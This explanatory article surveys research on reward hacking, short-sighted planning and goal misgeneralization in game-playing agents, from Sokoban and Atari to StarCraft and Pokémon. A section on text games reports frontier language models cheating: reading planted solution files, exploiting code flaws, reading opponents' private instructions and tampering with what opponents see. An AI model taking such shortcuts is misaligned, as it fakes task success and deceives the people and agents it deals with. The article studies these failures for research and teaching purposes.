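Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network extra time by showing it the opening position repeatedly without carrying out the moves it chose. They call each repetition a thinking step. Six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16. Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions.

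The researchers then looked at the levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but not with none. Without the extra time, the agent pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early on these levels, and much earlier than it did on average. With the extra time, it placed the first box later and finished the level. Because the researchers selected these levels by their outcome, the four-step figure describes the network's avoidable failures rather than its usual play. Still, it is what one would expect if the agent had been taking a quick point and locking the level.

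In one example, the agent first pushes box C one square to the right. It then tries to push box A to its target, but this blocks box B's route and makes the level unsolvable. After six thinking steps, the same network pushes A to its target first, which leaves room for B and then C.

Extra time didn't always help. In another level, the network placed the boxes in a worse order after thinking and had to backtrack. It solved one larger level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more.

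### Is the plan itself getting better?

An agent might do better after a pause for reasons unrelated to planning, so the researchers tested for planning with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted which way the agent would later push a box from there. It correctly predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance.

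As the network took more thinking steps, the plan that the probe read from it became longer and matched the agent's eventual moves more closely. When the researchers altered the network's activity to change the plan, the box went in the new direction about half the time. The success rate was 82.5% in a more lenient test, which counted a success if the box could be redirected in any of the three other directions. The network was therefore using the plan to choose its moves.

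The agent also seemed to take extra steps to give itself time to plan. Early in a level, it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although it lost 0.1 points for every step. Its plan at the start of such a circle was worse than at comparable moments in other episodes, and improved faster while it walked. Forcing the network to take six thinking steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it replaced many of the circles with standing still. Training had apparently taught the agent, without any instruction to pause, to give up a little reward early for a better chance of finishing.

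A second network, more than twice as large but without a memory, solved 59.4% of the medium levels, compared with 76.6% for the network with a memory. The second network also formed plans, but it had to compute them afresh at every step, so they didn't improve with time. The two designs differ in other ways, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

Taufeeque and colleagues are less sure whether the network searches, that is, whether it produces several plans and chooses the one with the highest predicted value. They found signs that it considered alternatives but no sign that it compared their predicted values. It may instead keep repairing one plan.

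### How the network builds a plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained and studied their own network of the same design. Using probes, they read the agent's future route and the directions in which it would push the boxes. The plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several parts developing at once. In one level, the network first formed a short, obvious route for a box, which was impossible, and then replaced it with a longer one. They also found that these plans emerged during training at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra computation.

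In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the process to individual parts of the network. The network's memory consists of channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. In many channels, a high number on a square means a box or the agent will move in a particular direction from there. For example, one channel might mark the squares from which a box will move right, and another the squares from which it will move down.

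The network starts a path by marking squares next to the boxes and targets. Learned connections then extend the path one square at a time, turning only when going straight fails. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path that runs into them and erase its last few steps. If two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

To confirm that these channels carry the plan, the researchers erased what 59 of them had stored from earlier steps, and the success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 remaining channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced the success rate by 41.3%.

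This mechanism may explain why the network can be short-sighted in a long level. If a path grows one square at a time, the agent may have to make its first move before the paths from the boxes and the targets have met. Until they meet, the agent has a plan for moving a box but hasn't checked that the plan leaves a way to finish the level. Thinking steps give the paths more time to grow.

More thinking time isn't always enough, though. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their network to larger boards and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved them on boards of up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones, however many thinking steps it had. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that strengthening the connections that extend paths by a factor of 1.4 let the network keep longer paths stable and solve a 40-by-40 level. At least some of the network's short-sightedness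 therefore came from a limit on how far it could sustain a plan, and this could be reduced without changing the rewards.

### Language models that stop exploring

Language models seem to have an advantage over agents that begin with random play, because they are trained on text about many games and can reason in words before they act. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested whether this prevents short-sighted choices, using Google's Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

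The main test was the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among several buttons. Each button gives a random reward, and some give more than others on average. The model saw its earlier choices and their rewards and had 50 presses to earn as much as it could. Nothing in this game can lock, but it still sets immediate reward against later success. If the best button so far averages 0.5 points per press, trying a new one sacrifices at most about half a point. If the new button averages 0.8 and 40 presses remain, switching to it earns about 12 points more.

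With ten buttons, the smallest model tried only 40% of them on average, and the two larger ones tried 65%. The models mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten presses. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45%. Schmied and colleagues call this greediness, because the models kept choosing the best of the few buttons they had tried. Reasoning in words helped a lot, as all three models tried only about a quarter of the ten buttons without it.

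The smallest model often had a different problem. When the researchers gave it a history in which one button appeared many times, it usually pressed that button again, whatever reward the button had given. The largest model mostly avoided this but remained greedy. A model that gets stuck on a poor choice may therefore be copying its history, without weighing an early reward against a later one.

### Correct reasoning, greedy choice

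Schmied and colleagues then tested whether the largest model was greedy because it lacked knowledge of a better method. They prompted it to write out and apply a well-known method, UCB (upper confidence bound). UCB gives each button a score equal to its average reward so far plus a bonus, which is larger for buttons the player has seldom tried. The player presses the button with the highest score.

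The model's reasoning identified the right button 87% of the time. Yet even then it often chose something else. The paper reports that it took the greedy action 58% of the time and the optimal action 21% of the time. These appear to be shares of all decisions, in which case about two-thirds of the correct calculations led to a greedy choice. (The paper's introduction gives a slightly different figure of 64%.)

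The researchers call this the "knowing-doing gap". Their test for "knowing" was fairly generous, because they counted a calculation as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, even if the other scores were wrong. But the model often chose greedily even when its own written calculation pointed to a different button, so miscalculation alone can't explain its greedy choices.

Making the 27-billion-parameter model try every button once at the start helped most, bringing it almost level with UCB. The model could choose well among buttons it had tried, so its main weakness was gathering information.

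Further training with rewards also helped. After 30,000 updates, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 12% more of the buttons, and an added reward of 1 for each untried button raised the share of buttons it tried from about 50% to 70%. When allowed 512 tokens of reasoning before each choice instead of 256, this model matched the trained 9-billion-parameter model. The Sokoban network also did better with more computation before it acted.

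The researchers also trained the smallest model to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Its average result against an opponent that moved at random rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and 0 a draw. Against a strong search program, it rose from −0.95 (losing nearly every game) to 0. Training improved its play, but the scores don't show whether it had been losing through short-sightedness or through ordinary mistakes, such as choosing an illegal move. The researchers had to list the legal moves for the model to get good results.

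These models are small by 2026 standards, and Schmied and colleagues acknowledged that their findings needed testing on the strongest models. The limit of 50 presses also gives a player with 20 buttons little time to benefit from exploring. The larger models sometimes did better than UCB with 20 buttons, which the researchers attribute to the short game. The evidence for greediness is therefore strongest with ten buttons.

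### Shortcuts in text games

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested much stronger language models in games to see how often they would take an unintended shortcut when one was available. Earlier studies had mostly relied on people or other language models to read records of play and judge whether the player had cheated. Roth and colleagues instead planted the shortcuts themselves, so that a program could detect when a model used one.

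The 21 adapted text games included Wordle, Minesweeper, Battleship and several negotiation games. In each game, the model also had access to simulated computer files. In the single-player games, these files could reveal the solution or a flaw in the game's code. In the two-player games, they could reveal the opponent's private instructions or let the model tamper with what the opponent saw.

Each of twelve models played every game in five runs of three games. The table gives the share of runs in which a model used a shortcut at least once:

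| Shortcut | Average over models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted solution | 12.7% | 0% | 56.3% |
| Flaw in the game's code | 34.8% | 8% | 50% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% | 60% |
| Tampering with what the opponent saw | 3.8% | 0% | 31.4% |

Averaged over the four kinds of shortcut, the rate of shortcut use ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. But how often a model used one kind did not reliably predict how often it used another. GPT-5.4 never used a planted solution but exploited a flaw in the code in 28% of runs. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but used a planted solution in only 10%.

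In a separate experiment with five of the models, the researchers made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses. They also made two other puzzles harder, adding disks to one and shuffling the tiles more in the other. For most models and games, shortcuts became more common as the puzzle became harder. A model that can solve a puzzle has less to gain from a shortcut, so limited ability can lead a model to exploit a flaw it would otherwise ignore.

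Models used shortcuts about as often under pressure to win as under a plain instruction to win, though the Claude and Gemini models used them less often as the pressure increased. Some prompts told the model to win in few turns and promised rewards for winning and punishment for losing. Others added that another model would replace it if it failed. Because these prompts combined speed with rewards and threats, the experiment can't isolate the effect of asking for a fast win. An explicit ban on shortcuts reduced their use in all the models but didn't eliminate it.

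When three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, a model that had used the planted solution once almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues take this as evidence that the behaviour is deliberate, along with written reasoning in which models described their actions as cheating. They accept that a model might sometimes open a file out of curiosity or trigger a flaw by accident. The standard prompts also left it unclear whether the model was allowed to look at the files.

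A model that uses a shortcut isn't necessarily short-sighted, because even a player that looked far ahead could choose the shortcut if the game records a win and no penalty follows. Using a shortcut is therefore more like the hallucinated Oracle in NetHack, where the test for success was at fault, than the early push in Sokoban, which made the agent fail the level. Reading a planted solution reliably led to more wins, but exploiting a flaw in the code sometimes brought little or no improvement.

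## What happens when the rewarding input is removed

If a coin keeps an agent from reaching the exit, the obvious fix to try is removing the coin. Researchers have made changes of this kind in several games, sometimes to repair an agent and sometimes to find out what it had learned. The results vary widely and depend a lot on what the designer removes and whether that happens before or after training. In Pokémon Red, an agent began exploring again once animated flowers stopped earning it rewards. In the Atari game Kangaroo, agents that had learned to punch monkeys scored nothing once the monkeys were gone.

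### Four ways to remove the coin

At the fork, a designer can remove the reward signal by leaving the coin in place but no longer rewarding the agent for it. The designer can also remove the coin, stop the agent from moving left to reach it, or hide the coin from the agent while leaving it in place and still worth a point.

| What the designer removes | Before training | After training, with no further learning |
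|---|---|---|
| The reward for the coin | The agent can learn to exit, if it ever reaches the exit | The agent still turns left |
| The coin itself | The same | The agent may still turn left |
| The move to the left | The agent can't get the coin and finds the exit more easily | The agent has to do something else, but may not know the way to the exit |
| The agent's view of the coin | The agent can still find the coin by accident and learn to turn left | The agent may still turn left |

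Changing the reward after training does not change an agent's behavior, because rewards affect the network only during training. A trained policy usually receives only the state as input, so it cannot detect that the coin no longer earns a reward.

Removing the coin after training tests what the agent learned. During training, "turn left at the fork" and "go to the coin" lead to the same moves. Without the coin, an agent that learned the first rule still turns left and locks itself in, but gets no reward. An agent that learned the second rule has no coin to head for and could do anything. Neither agent will have learned the route to the exit unless it reached the exit during training.

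Further training may be slow to help. Suppose the agent estimates what each turn is worth. The estimate is 1 for left, and 0 for right because the agent has never reached the exit. After each turn, the estimate for that turn moves a tenth of the way towards the reward the agent received. After 20 left turns without a coin, the estimate for left is still about 0.12, so an agent that always picks the higher estimate will keep turning left. It needs some random exploration to try the right-hand path, and then four more correct moves to reach the exit and receive its reward.

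Even if the coin is hidden before training, an agent that bumps into it can learn to go there without ever seeing it, because the coin is always in the same place.

### Rewarding novelty instead of points

A designer who removes a reward before training usually needs another to replace it. At the fork, for example, random play hardly ever reaches the exit, so an agent rewarded only for exiting would have little to learn from. In NetHack, the reward that Motif derived from a language model's preferences worked better than the game score it replaced.

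A more radical option is to drop every measure of progress. Suppose a robot has to find its way out of a maze, and each attempt is scored by how close it ends to the exit in a straight line. If the correct route begins by leading away from the exit, a dead end just short of the exit scores better than the first half of that route. A search that keeps the best-scoring attempts will then get better at reaching the dead end. Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley described in 2011, ignores the distance to the exit. It favours attempts that do something new, such as ending in a part of the maze that no earlier attempt reached, so it gives no credit for returning to a familiar dead end.

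Dharna, Lehman and colleagues describe low-scoring but interesting states as possible stepping stones to later success. At the fork, novelty search would count the coin as new once and then favour attempts that went elsewhere. It would still have to find the exit, but it would no longer spend most of its attempts on the coin. A large game, though, has far more new things to do than useful ones, so an agent could keep finding novelty for a very long time without getting near the end.

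It can also find behaviour that nobody had in mind. In a case that Dharna and colleagues collected, Batra and colleagues used an algorithm based on novelty search to find different ways for a simulated humanoid robot to move. They sorted the results by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. Simulations of this kind normally end an attempt when the robot's torso drops below a set height. The researchers removed that rule, and the robot immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Its feet hardly touched the ground, which the researchers had assumed was impossible. Apparently, the robot had stayed upright largely because of the height rule.

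### The flowers in Pokémon Red

An agent can farm a reward for novelty. Pokémon Red is a long role-playing game in which a player may take tens of thousands of actions before reaching a milestone such as beating a gym leader. To encourage exploration, a developer named Whidden rewarded an agent for reaching screens that looked new. His program kept a collection of shrunken screen images and compared the current screen with them. If it found no close match, it rewarded the agent and added the screen to the collection.

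This worked well at first, and the agent soon left the starting room. It then got stuck in a part of the first town where the water and flowers were animated and characters walked about. These movements combined to keep producing screens that the program counted as new. Ten elements that each cycle independently through four pictures, for example, can produce more than a million combinations. The agent could collect rewards more easily by staying in that spot than by walking to the next town.

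Whidden fixed the problem by raising the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones before it counted as new. This removed the reward for one source and kept it for everything else. The agent could still watch the flowers on the screen, but the animations no longer earned repeated rewards, and it began to explore the rest of the map.

The fix depended on new areas changing the screen more than a moving flower does. If the threshold were too high, the agent would presumably also miss rewards for new places that resemble old ones. Whidden describes the result from memory and gives no figures, and exploring the map is not the same as finishing the game. His account is good evidence that the animations were holding the agent back, but it doesn't show much about how far the agent could get after the fix.

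Dharna and colleagues class this as an example of the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent that seeks novelty gets stuck on something endlessly unpredictable. As an alternative, they consider changing what the agent perceives. An agent told only that flowers were present, without their exact shape and colour, could not have farmed the animation. But they suspect this might just move the problem, because the agent could look for new ways to trigger novelty in the simplified description.

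### Shields and borders in StarCraft II

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit of an army. Its designers rewarded the agents for damage, measured as the health or shield points the enemy lost. The Protoss, one of the game's three races, have shields that recover over time. According to Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, the agents learned to let Protoss units they could have killed recover, and then attack them again.

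Suppose an enemy has 100 health points and 50 shield points. Killing it outright earns the agents reward for 150 points of damage. If they let the shield recover fully three times and remove it each time before killing the enemy, they earn reward for 300. Like the respawning coin, the shield is a repeatable source of reward, but only while the enemy is alive.

Agents trained without the extra rewards for damage found a different way to avoid the task. Jakob Foerster, who also worked on the challenge, recalls that their rewards were rising and the researchers thought training was going to plan. When they watched the agents play, they saw that the units had learned to run out of the area where the agents controlled them. Control then passed to StarCraft II's built-in computer opponent, which was fairly good and fought the battle for them. The designers then changed how the boundary worked so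 that the built-in program could no longer take control.

The order in which the agents found the two exploits is unclear. Dharna and colleagues present the second as a result of the designers closing off the first, but Foerster places the second in the first experiments on the challenge. Together, the two accounts show that agents could avoid the intended task under either reward. The damage reward gave agents an incentive to prolong a fight. A plainer reward, presumably for winning, removed that incentive but left agents a way to win without learning to fight.

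### Kangaroo without monkeys

According to the documentation for Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo trying to reach the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey captive. But punching monkeys also earns points, and agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and do that. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) found that fighting monkeys led to scores 4.5 times higher than pursuing the goal in the manual. The monkeys, much like the coins at the fork, are a source of reward that draws agents away from the task.

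*HackAtari* is a set of altered Atari games, which the researchers made by overwriting values in the games' memory while they ran. They trained agents with PPO for 10 million frames, with three training runs for each version. Some agents trained on the original game and then played the altered one, while others trained on the altered game from the start. At least three people per game practised on the original and then played both versions. The average scores for five of the changes were:

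| Game and change | Agent: original game | Agent: change made after training | Agent: change made before training | People: original game | People: altered game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or falling coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Pong, opponent stands still after each return | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
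| Boxing, only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |

Scores in Kangaroo were bound to drop somewhat after training, because the agents could no longer earn points by punching monkeys. People's scores show that plenty of points were still available, but the agents earned none. They had not learned to climb to the joey and didn't start doing so even when the way was clear. The same happened in Donkey Kong, where people could walk safely to the end of the level once the barrels were gone.

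Removing the monkeys and coconuts *before* training didn't help either. This took away the tempting reward but left almost no points within reach. A random player also scored 0 in this version, so the agents seem to have had no reward to learn from.

Delfosse and colleagues then kept the monkeys and coconuts out but started each game on the first, second or third floor at random, so that the agent was sometimes close to the joey. These agents learned to reach it. Varied starting positions are also a remedy for training episodes that are too short. The closer starts were necessary, since removing the dangers alone had failed. It is harder to tell whether removing the monkeys also mattered without an agent that had the closer starts but still faced monkeys.

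Agents can learn to finish the level with the monkeys still there if they are also rewarded for progress towards the joey. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) added this reward in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their agents, which choose actions based on a list of objects rather than raw pixels, then completed levels. Ordinary networks without the reward got high scores but did not complete any.

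### Is it fair to test a finished agent?

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) repeated such tests with several learning algorithms and network designs. They made the games easier, because harder versions give people trouble too. The agents' scores fell sharply on the easier versions, but people's did not.

These tests can't fully support the claim in the paper's title. They all change a game after training has ended, and the agents get no chance to adapt. A person can learn from the first few minutes of the new version, and may also have guessed from the pictures that a kangaroo should rescue her joey. The agents had only the points to guide them. The tests measure what agents learned from the original game, and are poor evidence about what the same algorithms could learn from the new one.

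In *HackAtari*, an agent trained on ordinary Boxing scored almost nothing when limited to one arm, while an agent trained with one arm scored nearly as well as the original had with two. In Space Invaders, agents trained without shields scored higher than agents in the original game, possibly because the shields also block the player's own shots. In both games, the drop in score came from the agents' habits, and the altered version was quite learnable. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, retraining brought no improvement, which suggests that the altered versions gave too little reward.

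The unadapted score is still useful for studying short-term reward, though, because it shows whether an agent that was good at earning points had also learned to complete the task. In Kangaroo it clearly had not, and its score in the original game did not show this.

### Moving the coin in CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and ends the episode. Nothing else earns a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place.

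The coin is the intended goal here, so this game is almost the reverse of the fork. The agent had always found the coin at the far right, so "get the coin" and "run to the end of the level" led to the same behaviour. When the coin was moved, the agent usually still ran to the end of the level, although this earned nothing. It had learned a habit that used to earn reward, like an agent that still turns left at the fork after the coin has gone.

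The success rate alone can hide this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps still got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a simple baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a coin often lies on or near the path to the right. Being better at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference of 3.63 percentage points. When the researchers watched the trained agent, it carried on to the right past the coin instead of seeking it out.

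The earlier study suggests that the agents weren't completely indifferent to the coin. It estimated how often an agent that ignored the coin would run into it by making the coin invisible and recording when agents passed through its position. Agents that could see the coin missed it less often than this estimate predicted, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training. So the coin probably influenced the policy somewhat, but agents still ran past it in many levels.

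Varying the coin's position during training solved most of the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the failure became rarer as the researchers placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by a different group, repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere in the level. Even this modest variation means that the end of the level no longer predicts the reward exactly, so an agent that runs straight to the wall will sometimes miss the coin.

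This suggests an easy improvement to the fork. If the designer sometimes trains the agent without the coin, or with the coin on the right-hand path, the rule "always turn left" stops working reliably. The agent then has a reason to base its choice on what is there. But if the coin respawns in a long episode, the agent will still turn left whenever the coin is on the left, because that path gives the most reward.

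### Hiding the opponent in Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The agent gets no reward from the opponent's paddle, so hiding it should make little difference to an agent that watches the ball. Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Agents trained on the ordinary game fell to the level of random play, including networks trained with PPO and DQN and the researchers' own agents, which work from lists of objects.

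An agent can tell where the ball is from the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball's vertical position with a small delay. The correlation between the two is above 99%. The paddle may even be the more reliable guide, because the ball sometimes flickers on the screen. The researchers noticed the shortcut because their object-based agents end up as decision trees that a person can read, and one tree relied on the distance between the two paddles.

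Heat maps, which are commonly used to show which parts of the screen affect a network's choice, had not revealed the problem. They highlighted both paddles and the ball, which is consistent with sensible play. They could show that the opponent's paddle mattered, but not what the network used it for.

The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects *before* training. The agent learned to play both the ordinary game and the version with the invisible opponent. For an agent that learns from pixels, the equivalent would be to erase the opponent's paddle from every frame. *HackAtari* broke the link differently, by making the opponent stand still after each return. The opponent stays visible, but its position no longer shows where the ball is going. Ordinary agents did badly against this opponent. Agents trained against it scored 18.1, slightly more than the 16.0 that ordinary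 agents scored in the ordinary game.

Hiding the opponent worked better than hiding the coin would at the fork, because a hidden coin still earns a point and the agent still has an incentive to find it. The opponent's paddle was only a clue to the ball's position. Without that clue, the agent had to learn to return the ball properly, which was still its only way to earn points.

### Taking away actions

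Researchers who train agents on complex games often remove some of the controls first. Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020) note in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that all the top entrants in competitions based on Doom and Minecraft altered the available actions. Minecraft entrants often removed the "sneak" button, which an agent doesn't need, and the "backward" button, because an untrained agent wastes time moving back and forth.

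At the fork, disabling the move to the left makes the exit easier to find by chance and puts the coin out of reach. With four moves available at each of five steps, random play finds the exit once in 1,024 attempts on average. With three moves, it finds the exit once in 243 attempts, about four times as often. However, the designer has to know which actions the agent can do without. Disabling two more moves would make the exit certain, but the designer would then have solved the game for the agent.

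Kanervisto and colleagues tested whether removing actions helps in practice and got mixed results. In Obstacle Tower, a 3D platform game, agents learned more slowly whenever they could move backward. StarCraft II has hundreds of basic commands, and the researchers kept only the necessary ones. This improved results in two of four small tasks, building up an economy and producing soldiers, even at the very start of training, when the agents were still acting at random. It made no difference in the two simpler tasks, collecting scattered minerals and defeating a small enemy force.

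In Doom, agents with only a few buttons could find a goal in a room, but removing actions hurt their performance in harder scenarios. When they had to gather medical kits in a maze or fight enemies, they did better with more buttons, including those for moving backward and sideways. In six Atari games, the choice of buttons made little difference overall. In the racing game Enduro, agents did better with the full set of 18 actions than with the nine that the game uses, although the extra ones added nothing new.

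The researchers therefore recommend that designers start with only the necessary actions and add others back once the agent can learn. The study shows that removing actions can make learning easier or limit what an agent can achieve. But it doesn't directly test whether removing an action turns an agent from collecting points to finishing, because the actions it removed were mostly unnecessary or awkward, and none was the source of a misleading reward.

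All these agents trained with the reduced controls from the start. An agent that loses an action after training can do much worse, as happened in one-armed Boxing. People also did badly with one arm, averaging −12.8, slightly below a random player's −10.8, although the scores varied widely. So the drop in Boxing isn't peculiar to machines. The change to Boxing took away a useful ability, whereas the change to Kangaroo removed only obstacles.

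### Blocking one route after another

The Road Runner experiment is closer to the case at the fork because it blocked the actions that earned a misleading reward. A network blocked the agent's fatal moves, which mostly worked until the agent found a position that the network didn't classify as dangerous. Removing an action is reliable when it means disabling a button, but much less reliable when the designer has to recognise harmful uses of a button that the agent also needs for ordinary play.

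Dharna and colleagues describe a longer series of repairs that Baker and colleagues made to a game of hide-and-seek between two teams of agents. The first version had no outer boundary, so the hiding team, which had a head start, picked up a piece of wall and ran backwards away from the seekers forever, keeping the wall between them. Baker and colleagues then enclosed the playing area and added a penalty for leaving it.

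The agents then learned much of what the researchers had hoped for. The hiders blocked doorways with boxes, and the seekers used ramps to get over walls. But they also found faults in the physics simulation. Seekers climbed onto boxes and "surfed" across the floor to the hiders' shelter, since the simulation let them move without touching the ground. Hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them through the outer wall at just the right angle.

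Closing the first loophole was still worthwhile, because the teams could not have learned to build shelters while one of them was running away forever. But the reward for hiding or finding stayed the same, so teams could still gain by exploiting any other flaw in the simulation that helped them. The number of such flaws matters more than how well the designers repair any one of them. One repair is enough in the fork game, which has a single coin and a single door, but nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a physics simulation.

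### Predicting the result

Removing the rewarding input can restore task completion if doing the task is then the best way to earn reward and the agent comes across some of that reward early in training. Both conditions hold in Pong when the opponent is hidden, and in Kangaroo when the dangers are removed and the agent starts near the joey. For the StarCraft agents, doing the task was not the best way to earn reward, because they could win by leaving the battlefield. In Kangaroo with only the dangers removed, the agent did not come across the reward for doing the task early in training.

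A designer can partly check the second condition in advance by running a random player on the reduced game. In *HackAtari*, a random player scored 0 in both of the altered games that PPO failed to learn, Kangaroo and Donkey Kong. But it also scored 0 in Freeway when the cars moved in line or all had the same colour, and PPO learned both versions well. A random score of zero is therefore only a warning, because a reward too rare to appear in a handful of test games may still turn up often enough in 10 million frames for PPO to learn from it.

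A removal can also be temporary, as in Freeway. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents using another algorithm, C51, failed to learn the game when they had to choose an action on every frame. Random play hardly ever got the chicken across ten lanes of traffic, since each collision pushed it back. The researchers stopped the cars for the first 7 million steps, and the agent learned that reaching the top earns a point. They then let the cars move for the last 3 million steps, and the agent learned to avoid them. Stopping the cars made the reward easier to reach and so gave the agent more to learn from, whereas removing the monkeys from Kangaroo took away most of the points the agent could reach.

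Bringing back a *tempting* object is riskier. An agent that learned to reach the exit without a coin may well ignore the coin when it returns, at least while its policy stays fixed. With a single coin and a discount factor close to 1, further training should not change this, because the exit is still the better choice. With a respawning coin in a long episode, turning left to collect it becomes the best policy again. Training without the coin changed the agent's starting policy but not the game's rewards, so a good learner will probably go back to turning left if training resumes.

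## Designing intermediate rewards that do not mislead

Removing the monkeys from Kangaroo left agents with almost nothing to learn from. Games in which success is rare often need a reward for progress, but an agent may be able to farm that reward just as it farms coins.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. Part of each circle took it closer to the goal and earned reward, and the rest brought no penalty. Klassen (2016) quotes the passage describing this behaviour in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

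Klassen reduces the problem to a short track on which the agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains a point each time it goes forward and back. With no discounting and no time limit, it can earn more than 100 points without ever finishing.

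Modern algorithms fail in the same way. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained PPO agents to cross a small grid, where a wall or a line of lava with a single gap separated the start from the goal. In one version, agents earned a bonus for every move that reduced their straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task. An agent could collect bonuses with a discounted total of about 2 by moving back and forth between two squares, while the reward for reaching the goal was less than 1.

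### Paying for changes in potential

The obvious repair is to charge the agent for moving away as much as it earned for moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general rule. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

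$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor used in training. The theorem says that adding F never changes which policies are optimal, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

The reason is that the extra rewards cancel along any path. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, their discounted sum is

$$\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\bigr] + \gamma\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\bigr] + \gamma^2\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\bigr] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

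Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero. The second depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

With γ = 1, an agent gains no extra reward from a loop, because the loop starts and ends at the same potential. On Klassen's track, if the potential rises by 3 with each position, a step forward gives 2 points and a step back gives −4. Going forward and back loses the agent 2 points, the same as before the designer added the potentials.

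With γ below 1, a loop can earn a little extra shaping reward, but it brings no advantage. Suppose the agent is in a state with a potential of −1, and γ is 0.99. A six-step loop back to that state earns about 0.06 in shaping reward. But it also delays the shaping reward that the agent will receive between this state and the end of the episode. That reward is worth 1 point in discounted terms, and the six-step delay lowers its value by the same 0.06. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore warns against the common claim that a loop generates no shaping reward. Single steps in a loop can earn a positive amount, but the theorem rules out a loop that becomes worthwhile only because of the shaping.

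Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing about the game's rules or rewards, potential-based rewards are the only additions based on the agent's moves that are sure to preserve the optimal policies. Other rewards may be harmless in a particular game, but the designer has to check. Bonuses that an agent can collect only once also need checking, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out in a discussion of reward functions written by language models. An agent can't farm a one-time bonus, but the bonus can still change which course of action is best. At the fork, a single coin worth 12 would keep the agent from the exit.

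Designers can also use potentials to reward subgoals. Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid where the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal. Each flag raised the potential by the same amount, which they based on a rough estimate of how many steps the whole task would take.

### The fork with potentials

At the fork, a designer could set the potential to 0 at the start, to 2, 4, 6 and 8 on the squares leading to the exit, and to 0 at the exit. With γ = 1, each of the first four moves to the right earns 2 points. The last move also earns 2, which is the exit's 10 points minus the 8 points of potential lost on reaching it. The total is still 10, but it is now spread evenly over the five moves. A planner that looks three steps ahead finds 6 points on the right and 1 on the left, so it turns right.

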